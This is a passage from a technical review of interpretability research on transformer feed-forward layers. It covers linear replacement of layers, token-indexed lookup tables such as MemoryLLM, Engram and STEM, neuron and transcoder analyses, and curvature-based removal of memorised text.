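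### Does attention supply the task and feed-forward layers the words?

Together, these findings suggest that attention brings in a reusable task signal, while feed-forward layers supply what is specific to each word. *Fact Finding*, the study of athletes in Pythia 2.8B, supports the claim about feed-forward layers, because early ones looked up each athlete's sport whether or not the prompt required it.

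*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes something similar for small models that predict the next state in a sequence. An attention output identifies the rule behind the sequence, and the following feed-forward layer uses that rule to make a prediction from the current state. The researchers tested this by replacing the attention output with one from a different sequence. In one version of the experiment, the later parts of the model took the rule from the replacement alone. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) suggests that a language model may work the same way when given sums whose answers are one too high. Attention heads would write "+1" and later layers would apply it, but the paper leaves the role of the feed-forward layers to future work.

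Merullo and colleagues propose a different division, between recalling and copying. They removed 24 late feed-forward layers from BLOOM and compared its accuracy on two nearly identical tasks. Accuracy fell by 17 points when the answer was a word already in the prompt, such as "brown", but by 73 points, to 1%, when the model had to change it to "Brown". This is good evidence that late feed-forward layers matter more for transforming a word than for copying it. But capitalising is a general operation, so the result doesn't show that these layers supply word-specific content.

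Other findings are evidence against assigning word-specific content to feed-forward layers alone. The heads for Cusco and Valencia are one example. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that carries a country's name to the end of the prompt and also converts some countries into their capitals. The head can make this conversion even from the country's plain embedding, so earlier feed-forward layers need not have retrieved the capital first. In Yang and colleagues' work, the components that supply the answer are also attention heads, and amplifying the lexical task heads made more of these answer-supplying heads favour the right answer.

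The proposal that feed-forward layers supply word-specific information also has exceptions. The vector that turned "China" into "Beijing" came from a feed-forward layer, but it was useful because it was not specific to one country. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) also takes its task signal from late feed-forward outputs. Its experiments can't show which component supplies the word-specific part, because they test that part by replacing the whole residual stream.

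Position in the prompt may explain some of this, since feed-forward updates seem to be specific at a name and more general at the end of the prompt. Attention heads can both carry the task and retrieve the answer. The division of labour therefore describes some steps fairly, but not the two kinds of layer in general.

A more direct test would be to add a function vector to the model while holding all later feed-forward outputs at the values they had without it. If the model could no longer perform the task, the feed-forward layers would be responding to the vector. If it still succeeded, attention could carry out the task without any change in the feed-forward outputs.

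## How much of a layer's work depends on the current token alone

To test whether a table with one row per token could replace a feed-forward layer, some researchers have measured what the layers of ordinary models do, and others have trained new models in which the layers, or parts of them, are such tables. The measurements so far address a slightly different question. The new models show that a table can do much of a layer's work, but they don't show that ordinary layers are tables.

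### Replacing a layer with a linear map

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested how much a trained model needs the nonlinear function in its feed-forward layers. Without that function, a layer's two weight matrices would combine into one, and the layer would compute Wx + b. Balogh recorded a layer's inputs and outputs at 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the W and b that best reproduced the outputs, and replaced the layer with this linear map. Balogh then measured the harm as the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

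| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest to replace | Most expensive to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8, +1.6% | Layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | All 36 | Layer 5, +0.4% | Layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5, +8.6% | Layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12, +3.1% | Layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6, +7.4% | Layer 2, +31.7% |
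| Pythia-2.8B | All 32 | Layer 10, +1.9% | Layer 0, +513.2% |

Layers are numbered from 0. The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, whose replacement Balogh calls catastrophic.

Pythia-2.8B shows most clearly that middle layers can be replaced with little harm to performance. Replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 reduces performance by less than 4%, while replacing a layer at either end reduces it much more. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers below this 4% threshold. The results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support that claim, though an untested layer might.

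A layer can do important work even if replacing it with a simpler function barely raises perplexity. Deleting the first block ruined the predictions of every GPT-2 model that Lad and colleagues tested, yet replacing the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Large with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.8%. That layer's work may be essential but nearly linear.

Perplexity also rises quickly when several layers are replaced together. Replacing twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps raised it by 246%. Balogh then replaced only four layers and trained the rest of the model further, which lowered perplexity by 10.2%. Balogh concluded that the nonlinear layers had been "actively harmful", but further training of the unaltered model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so most or all of the gain could have come from the training. Perplexity fell most, by 17.3%, in a version that learned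 how to mix the linear map with the original layer.

### A linear map can also hold a list

One matrix that works for nearly every token sounds like a shared operation. It could also be an associative memory. Suppose that the vectors e_1, …, e_n for *n* tokens have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another, and that u_1, …, u_n are any outputs at all. The matrix

W = Σ_i u_i e_iᵀ

then gives W e_i = u_i for every token. It holds a separate entry for each one, and no entry helps to predict another.

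The size of the matrix limits how long such a list can be. GPT-2 Medium uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, so one linear map can store at most 1,024 unrelated outputs exactly, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. However, a few hundred common tokens make up roughly half of ordinary text, so a map that stored those and approximated the rest could do little harm on average. Balogh evaluated the maps on held-out text, but that text consists mostly of the same tokens. A better test for a shared operation would fit the map on some tokens in the vocabulary and evaluate it on others.

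Average perplexity can also hide errors in the cases that matter most to the dispute over whether feed-forward layers store facts. In Pythia 2.8B, feed-forward layers 2 to 6 look up athletes' sports, and Google DeepMind's researchers showed that no linear read-out of the two parts of a name could give the right sport for every athlete. Replacing one of those layers with a linear map might therefore lose part of the lookup, but athletes' names are so rare in ordinary text that average perplexity would hardly change.

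### Does the token show where a linear map will fail?

Balogh's main claim about tokens comes from a second experiment. At each position in a text, Balogh computed

δ = loss with the linear map − loss with the original layer

where the loss is the model's error in predicting the next token. A simple classifier then had to tell from the layer's input whether δ at that position was above or below the median. One classifier received the whole input x, another only the token's embedding e, and a third only the difference c = x − e, which Balogh calls context.

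The results for GPT-2 Medium use AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random position of one kind above a random position of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

| Layer | Whole input | Token only | Context only | Token type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

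Balogh's results support a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the need for nonlinearity is "fully contextual" and that token identity adds nothing. Every classifier scored close to chance, and the token alone accounted for most of the small margin above it. At layer 12, the whole input scored 0.079 above chance and the token alone scored 0.068. Even at layer 23, where context had its largest advantage, the token accounted for more than half of the margin. The last column, which presumably refers to categories such as content words and punctuation, matches the whole input at every layer, which is hard to reconcile with Balogh's conclusion.

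Calling the difference c "context" is also misleading, because c includes the outputs of all earlier layers, which can depend on the token. Suppose that an earlier feed-forward layer adds 2e to the residual stream at every token and attention adds nothing. The input to the next layer is 3e, so c = 3e − e = 2e. A classifier given only c then has complete information about the token, even though the rest of the sentence has contributed nothing.

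More importantly, δ doesn't measure what determines the layer's output. If a layer computed exactly the linear map We for each token, its output would depend on the token alone, but δ would be zero everywhere and a classifier would have nothing to predict. A failure to predict δ from the token is therefore compatible with a layer whose output depends only on the token.

Balogh's strongest evidence is a test on new text. At layer 12, 221 tokens had an average δ above 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. Balogh could check 149 of them in other Wikipedia articles, where only 47 still averaged above 0.05 and 40 had a negative average. Across tokens, the correlation between the original averages and the new ones was 0.04 for the Wikipedia articles and −0.06 for fiction.

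So a list of tokens does not reliably predict where the linear map fails. But the averages were very noisy, which would weaken the correlation even if tokens did differ. The median δ at this layer was 0.003, while one position in twenty had a δ of 0.45 or more. With ten occurrences, a single δ of 0.5 is enough to put a token on the list, and that token would usually not make the list in another text.

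A more direct measurement would compare the layer's outputs themselves. Let m_w be the average output at token *w* over many sentences and m the average over all tokens. The share of the output that the current token explains is

1 − (average of ‖FFN(x) − m_w‖²) / (average of ‖FFN(x) − m‖²)

If m_w is computed on one set of sentences and the comparison is made on another, a share near 1 means a table of m_w values could nearly replace the layer, and a share near 0 means knowing the token barely helps predict the output. One could also replace the layer with this table and compare the increase in perplexity with the increase from using the linear map.

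Older evidence suggests that the share of a layer's work that depends on the current token alone would fall with depth. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) measured how much information the vector at each position carries about the current token. In a language model, this information decreased from layer to layer, while information about the next token increased. Later feed-forward layers receive these vectors, so they have less and less information about the current token to work with, though the measurement doesn't cover the layers' outputs.

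The need for nonlinear processing can be predicted, despite the near-chance scores. In GPT-2 small, Balogh's follow-up, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), predicted which tokens need it with 79.2% accuracy, based only on which of the layer's neurons were on or off. Using the neurons' exact activations gave 78.8%. Removing the last feed-forward layer raised perplexity by 10.1% at tokens where seven usually active neurons were all on, and by 43.3% where all seven were off. The follow-up used a different target, sorting tokens by how far the layer's output departs from a linear fit, and its classifier's inputs were neurons that help compute that output. Its higher accuracy doesn't show whether the token or the rest of the sentence switched the neurons on.

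### A model whose feed-forward layers see only the token

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, took the other route. At Apple, they trained language models in which no feed-forward layer receives any context. With x_L for the vector that enters layer L at one position, a standard model computes

x̃_L = x_L + attention(x_L)

x_(L+1) = x̃_L + FFN_L(x̃_L)

and MemoryLLM computes

x_(L+1) = x_L + attention(x_L) + FFN_L(x_0)

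where x_0 is the token's embedding. Each layer has its own weights and rescales the embedding in its own way, but all of them start from the same x_0. Attention works as usual, and it can read what the feed-forward layers have added at earlier positions.

Because the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, each feed-forward layer can produce at most 128,256 different outputs. After training, the researchers can compute all of these outputs once, store them in a table and discard the layers. For the largest model, which has 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, the table holds about 6.3 billion numbers.

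The rows of the table can't all be independent, however, because only about 805 million feed-forward weights generate its 6.3 billion numbers. Jaiswal and colleagues also found that tokens with similar meanings or uses activate similar sets of neurons. In the first layer, the activations formed clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. So although each feed-forward layer's output at a token depends on that token alone, the computation that produces it is at least partly shared between tokens.

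The researchers trained models of about 250 million, 750 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, alongside standard models with the same training settings. The results after 50 billion tokens included the following.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use after tabulation | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
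| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Standard | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

At equal total size, removing context from every feed-forward layer, as MemoryLLM does, raised perplexity by 12% on web text and 18% on Wikipedia, a modest loss for such a drastic change. The gap narrowed as training grew from 25 billion to 150 billion tokens. MemoryLLM also beat a standard model with slightly more parameters in use, although the fairness of that comparison depends on whether storage for the table is counted.

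### Recall, reasoning and the mixed version

To find out what the token-only layers contribute, Jaiswal and colleagues multiplied the layers' outputs in the 1-billion-parameter model by a factor α, which they lowered from 1 to 0.5. They report that this hurt performance on recall tasks much more than on reasoning tasks. At α = 0.5, accuracy fell by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions that they count as recall. Among the tasks they count as reasoning, it fell by 11% on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), 3% on PIQA (everyday physical situations), 4% on Winogrande and 1% on BoolQ.

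Part of this contrast arises because the intact model did little or no better than guessing on two of the tasks, so its scores there had little room to fall. It was right 52% of the time on Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers. It scored 62% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but always answering "yes" would score about the same. Chance is 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag and 50% on PIQA. The model lost 75% of its advantage over chance on ARC-Easy, 35% on HellaSwag and 11% on PIQA. A difference between tasks remains, but it rests on fewer tasks and is less clear-cut.

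The grouping of tasks is also debatable. The largest fall, 70%, was on LAMBADA, which is grouped with the recall tasks. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and its designers chose passages in which that word depends on the wider context. Token-only layers may simply be needed to read the passage.

The mixed version, Flex-MemoryLLM, restores some of the context. A standard feed-forward layer in this design has about 8h² weights, where h is the length of the vectors. Flex-MemoryLLM uses up to 3h² of them for a linear map applied to the residual stream and the rest for the token-only part. With 3h² in the linear map and 1.2 billion parameters in total, the model performed almost as well as a standard model of the same size after training on 150 billion tokens.

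In Flex-MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers, the nonlinear part receives only the current token, while context passes through a linear part. This fits Balogh's finding that a linear map can replace many middle layers with little loss in performance. Together, these results suggest that nonlinear processing of context in the feed-forward layers adds little to average prediction, at least in models of up to about 3 billion parameters and when attention can also process context. The results reported for Flex-MemoryLLM are perplexities, which would barely change if the model handled rare names poorly.

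### Tables for short sequences of tokens

A table indexed by single tokens has no entry for "Milky Way". Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built one that does. Their module, Engram, comes from DeepSeek and Peking University, and it sits beside the ordinary layers instead of replacing them. At each position it does the following:

1. It merges trivial variants of tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple".
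2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and converts each sequence into several row numbers with a fixed formula, called a hash. Different sequences can share a row by accident, but they rarely share all of their rows.
3. It joins the rows into one vector e and computes a gate from e and the current residual stream vector h:

 α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

4. It adds α W_V e to the residual stream, after a small adjustment that uses neighbouring positions.

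The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Through h, the rest of the sentence can change how much of the retrieved rows the module adds, but not which rows it retrieves. In practice, the gate opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The comparison model was a mixture of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks and each token passes through only a few. Cheng and colleagues cut the selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55 and gave the freed parameters to two Engram modules, at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

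| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied, mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

PopQA scores hardly changed, although they should have risen the most if the tables mainly added facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with the tables, the early layers no longer need to assemble familiar phrases, leaving more layers for other processing. In support, they found that the vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those after about layer 12 of the comparison model. In a smaller model, a single module also worked best at layer 2, near the depth at which Llama 2-7B joins word fragments.

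Tables could not fully replace experts. In two series of smaller models, prediction was best when 20–25% of the parameters not used for each token went to tables and the rest to experts. A model that gave tables 60% did about as well as one with no tables.

In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced Engram at Baidu with smaller models and got mixed results. Adding it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 23.19 to 22.29 in a 340-million-parameter model, but made no real difference in a 1-billion-parameter model (15.57 without it and 15.60 with it). Their tables were much smaller than DeepSeek's, so this is weak evidence about large models. They report that DeepSeek has since adopted Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

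### Which part of a layer can be a table

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, put a table inside the feed-forward layer. A gated layer multiplies two lists of numbers that it computes from its input, and STEM replaces one of them with a stored row:

standard: W_out [φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)]

STEM: W_out [φ(W_gate x) ⊙ U_t]

Here U_t is the row for the current token *t*, and each layer has its own table. Training adjusts each row separately, so this table is a list in the full sense, unlike the one computed from MemoryLLM.

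A model of about 350 million parameters averaged 50.9% on eight tests with such tables in a third of its feed-forward layers, compared with 49.7% for the standard model. The average was 54.2% with tables in half of the layers and 53.4% with tables in all but the first. At the 1-billion-parameter scale, the average rose from 55.8% to 56.6%. The STEM models did slightly less computation per token but had far more parameters in total (1.14 billion instead of 0.37 billion in the first case), so the gains are partly due to extra storage.

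When Sadhukhan and colleagues replaced the gate with a table instead, the average fell to 49.1%, below the standard model. They conclude that the gate must read the context. This makes sense, since a fixed gate multiplied by W_in x would leave the layer with no nonlinear response to context. But the evidence is thin, because the two versions differ by 1.8 points and the one with the table in the gate did better on three of the eight tests.

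They also replaced the rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every STEM layer. Given the prompt "The capital of Spain is", the model's first choice changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin". Replacing the rows for "United States" with those for "California" made the model write about Sacramento. They interpret this as evidence that the rows hold the facts. But the swap would work just as well if the rows only identified the country and later layers supplied the capital, much as changing the word in the prompt would change an ordinary model's answer. The results do show that the rows can outweigh the token embedding and the attention layers, which both still carried information from "Spain".

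A single row has to serve every sense of a word such as "bank". *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) therefore gives each token several rows and selects two of them based on the current residual stream vector. This allows a clean comparison between one fixed row per token and a choice that depends on context. However, the module feeds its result into attention instead of the feed-forward layer, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about feed-forward layers.

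In a model with 135 million parameters outside the tables, fixed entries reduced the prediction error from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte. Selectable entries of the same total size reduced it to 0.8621, so fixed entries gave more than 90% of the improvement that selectable entries did. In a model with 600 million parameters, fixed entries had a lower error than selectable ones (0.7427 against 0.7461), but selectable entries did better on a combined score from 22 tests.

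Li and colleagues compared 670 pairs of sentences that share a word. At 117 of 144 places in the model, the selection differed more when the word had different senses than when it had the same one. But separating senses this way did little to improve prediction, perhaps because the ordinary layers already separate them.

### From built models to ordinary ones

All of these designs still use context through attention, and most also use context in the part that holds the table.

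| Model | What selects the stored entry | What else reads the context in that module | Ordinary feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM | Current token | Nothing | None |
| Flex-MemoryLLM | Current token | A linear map | None |
| STEM | Current token | The gate | Usually two thirds remain |
| Engram | Last two and three tokens | The gate | All remain, with fewer experts |
| MoME | Current token and context | The choice of entries and a gate | All remain |

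These results show that a model can reach a certain level of performance with tables in certain places. MemoryLLM, for instance, shows that a language model can predict text reasonably well without context in its feed-forward layers. The results don't show how an ordinary model divides the same work, because training fits every part of a model to the parts around it.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the finished Engram model, it kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's knowledge. The TriviaQA score fell from 50.7 to about 15, but a comparison model that never had tables scored 48.8, so ordinary layers could evidently have learned most of the same answers. The facts depend on the tables in only one of the models because the two were built differently, and neither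 result shows where a third model would store them. Some of the loss may also come from a failure to recognise names, as the tables seem to help with familiar phrases in general.

The size of a performance gap is also a poor guide to how much ordinary feed-forward layers use context. MemoryLLM's 12% gap could understate this use, because its attention layers could have taken over that work during training. The gap could also overstate it, because feed-forward layers in a standard model can build on the outputs of earlier ones, while those in MemoryLLM receive only the token's embedding. If a model's feed-forward layers received one another's outputs but nothing from attention, their outputs would still depend only on the token and could still be stored in a table. Comparing such a model with MemoryLLM would show how much of the gap is due to the missing context.

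For ordinary models, the best evidence still comes from experiments that hold the current token fixed and change what precedes it. When Llama 2-7B joins word fragments, an early feed-forward layer combines the last fragment with a signal from the first. In Pythia 2.8B, the feed-forward layers that look up athletes must distinguish Michael Jordan from other people called Jordan. No table indexed by the current token alone could do either, but one indexed by the last two tokens could do both for two-token words and names if each pair had its own entry.

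## What single neurons and weight directions contain

A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons, so some neurons in a layer could hold token-specific associations while others carry out shared operations. The same neurons could also do both, in different combinations. Experiments on whole layers can't detect such a mixture, so researchers also study parts of a layer. They describe the texts that activate a neuron, or they remove selected neurons or parts of a weight matrix and measure what the model loses.

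### The texts that activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues studied what individual keys respond to in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, computed each one's activation at every position in the training text, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified each as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

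The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 onward, most were semantic, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. To check this trend, the researchers deleted single tokens from the texts for 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, as expected if upper neurons depend less on a particular word.

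These labels describe a neuron's input. To study its output, Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's value vector into token scores and checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Some neurons in the upper layers seem to store continuations. The value vector of one neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92% of the neuron's top 50 texts, as in "owing in large part". Most neurons failed the test, but the test is strict, because a value vector that promotes many related words will rarely rank the right one first.

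Most predictions did not come from a single neuron. On ordinary text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. When the layer's top token did match a neuron's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may hold very common patterns, while other predictions need a combination of neurons.

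The main weakness of this method is that 25 texts cover only a tiny part of a neuron's activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how distinct each neuron's activating texts were in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons did about as well at their strongest activations as features from a separate network trained to find them, but noticeably worse across the whole range of activations. A label based on the top texts can therefore be accurate and still miss most of what a neuron responds to.

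Even a complete label for a neuron would only describe a correlation between its activation and certain texts. A neuron that responds to television shows might add one general signal to all texts about them, promote the title of a single programme, or have no effect on the prediction. The label also comes from texts the model processed in training, so it doesn't show what the neuron would do for a new word.

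### Neurons compared with learned features

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often train a separate network to find units that respond more selectively. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. A transcoder also uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

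Ye and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons. For layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model wrote a short description of each feature and neuron, then used it to predict when that feature or neuron would activate. Features scored 0.782 on average and neurons 0.710, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token raised the neurons' score to 0.772. However, neurons in a model with random, untrained weights scored 0.679, so most of each score is not due to what the model has learned.

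A human annotator also labelled 50 units of each kind without being told where they came from.

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten most active only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Ye and colleagues' annotator found no clear pattern for nearly three quarters of the neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues' students found one for every neuron. The two studies used different models and different criteria. Geva and colleagues required only three similar texts out of 25, while Ye and colleagues' annotator judged whether the ten top texts had a clear pattern overall. Because one person made all 200 of these judgements, small differences between the rows mean little.

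The neurons and the transcoder features were also largely different units. When their directions were compared, 41% of the neurons had no similar transcoder feature, and 66% of the features had no similar neuron. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons' functions into simpler parts, or may have learned features that the layer doesn't use.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results give some support to the second explanation. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they identified features that match a single neuron in both what they respond to and what they add. These were a minority of all features but accounted for around half of the feature activations in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the layer's response to small input changes less closely. In early layers, where models join word fragments, few features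 matched a neuron.

In one test directly relevant to token-specific associations, they looked for the units that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, even though their activations separated the phrases from other text almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.988). A neuron can evidently help detect a phrase without being dedicated to it. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

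This is good evidence against each phrase having its own neuron, and it agrees with *Fact Finding*, which found no neurons reserved for individual athletes. It isn't evidence against stored phrases, since a combination of neurons can also form an entry. The high figure for transcoders doesn't show that the layer has such entries either, because training may have added them to the transcoder to improve its accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore recommends finding out how much neurons can explain before turning to learned features. It acknowledges, though, that a reasonably complete account of one behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

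### Sorting components by the predictions they affect

A component's role can also be defined by the predictions to which it contributes. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, did this for 160 facts in OLMo-7B, at some 40 points during training and in the finished model. For each token in a sentence such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", they traced the prediction back through the model and kept only the attention heads and feed-forward layers that made a large enough contribution. They then gave each component the broadest role for which it qualified:

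- *General*: it contributes throughout the sentences.
- *Entity*: it contributes at the subject and the answer.
- *Relation-answer*: it contributes to the answers for one kind of question, such as capitals.
- *Fact-answer*: it contributes to the answer for one particular fact.

During training, the number of attention heads that contributed rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99, and the fact-answer heads changed roles most often. All 32 feed-forward layers contributed, and most had a general role from early in training. Many of these layers switched to the relation-answer role when the model's accuracy passed 80%, after roughly 150 billion tokens, but layers that specialised usually returned to the general role later.

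Hakimi and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers may be a stable backbone that refines what attention produces. This doesn't establish that the layers carry out general processing stages, because the roles assigned to components describe where they contribute, not what they contribute. A layer full of token-specific entries would therefore also count as general. The comparison with attention is also uneven, because a whole feed-forward layer contains many neurons and an attention head is a much smaller unit. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that grouping so many neurons makes a general label more likely, and that their higher threshold for feed-forward layers (0.90, against 0.10 for heads) may exaggerate the effect.

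### Twenty-seven neurons and the rest of a layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examines the 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. Balogh assigns 27 of them a specific role in "routing", or determining how strongly the layer intervenes, and describes the other 3,040 or so as holding distributed content that nobody can read neuron by neuron.

Balogh found the main routing neurons in the earlier study of when GPT-2 small needs nonlinear processing. Seven neurons were active 75–99% of the time at tokens where a linear map reproduced the layer's output well, but only 16–26% of the time at tokens where the map did worst. Neuron 2123 showed the reverse pattern, with rates of 0.4% and 80.7%. None of 1,000 random groups of eight neurons with similar activity levels showed as strong a relationship, and neither did the same neurons in an untrained model, so the pattern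 comes from training.

Neuron 2123 activates strongly on about 11% of tokens. Balogh sorts this neuron and 19 others into three groups, then measures how much perplexity rises on those tokens when each group's output is set to zero.

| Group | Neurons | Apparent job | Size relative to layer's output | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Promote common words such as "the" and "and" | 54% | +0.2% |
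| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

The five core neurons come closest here to a shared contribution, since they push towards the same few words at a great many tokens. They also produce the largest output, yet the model performs almost as well without them. Removing all 20 neurons raised perplexity by 2.1%, while removing the whole layer raised it by 16.9% in the earlier study. The effects of removing neurons don't simply add up, but most of the layer's usefulness seems to depend on the neurons that Balogh could not describe.

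Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares the neuron to a display that shows the result of a vote, since removing the display wouldn't change the result. The name "routing neuron" is therefore misleading, because the neuron's activity reliably indicates which tokens the layer will change most but doesn't control what happens to them.

Balogh also argues that the layer doesn't store facts. On 160 factual prompts, the unlabelled neurons' combined output put the right answer among its top ten tokens only 18 times. Most of those 18 answers were nearly dictated by the prompt, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", and none were among the 15 capitals tested. Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to 20 prompts. The search selected many of the same neurons regardless of the fact, and zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised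 the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 small doesn't look up capitals in its last feed-forward layer at the end of the prompt. It doesn't support Balogh's wider claim that ROME changes routing decisions instead of stored facts, because ROME edits much earlier layers, at the end of the subject's name, and other components have normally retrieved the answer by the last layer. "Distributed content" is mainly a name for the 3,040 neurons left over after Balogh labelled the rest. The experiment shows that these neurons seldom produce a fact by themselves, but it doesn't show what they contain.

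The pattern may also be specific to this model. Balogh didn't find it in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, but looked in layer 11, which is the last layer only in the small model. For GPT-2 Medium, Balogh reports on neuron 2123, which is unrelated to the small model's neuron of the same number. *Darkness Visible* predicts that larger models have a similar structure in their own last layers, but this hasn't been tested.

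### Removing weight directions that few inputs use

Memorised content need not sit in particular neurons. It could also occupy *directions* in a weight matrix, each of which responds to one pattern across the whole input and produces one pattern across the whole output. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions that matter to only a few inputs. For a weight matrix W, their method has four steps:

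1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. At each token, record the input x to the matrix and the gradient g, which gives the effect on the model's error of a small change in the matrix's output.
2. Average the products x xᵀ and g gᵀ over all tokens to get two matrices, A and G. The eigenvectors v_j of A are the main directions in which the inputs vary, and their eigenvalues μ_j measure how strongly. The eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i of G do the same for the gradients.
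3. Rewrite W as a sum of directions, W = Σ_ij c_ij u_i v_jᵀ.
4. Rank the directions by λ_i μ_j. Keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and set the other c_ij to zero.

The product λ_i μ_j estimates the *curvature* of a weight direction, or how sharply the model's error rises on average when that direction changes. In an invented example, every text uses one direction, with a curvature of 1, while one text in 10,000 uses another, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all texts, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, so the edit would remove the second direction, although it matters a hundred times more than the first to the texts that use it.

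Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to the W_in and W_gate matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They tested it on memorised passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. The edit also affected other abilities, some much more than others.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
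| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA (facts) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% |
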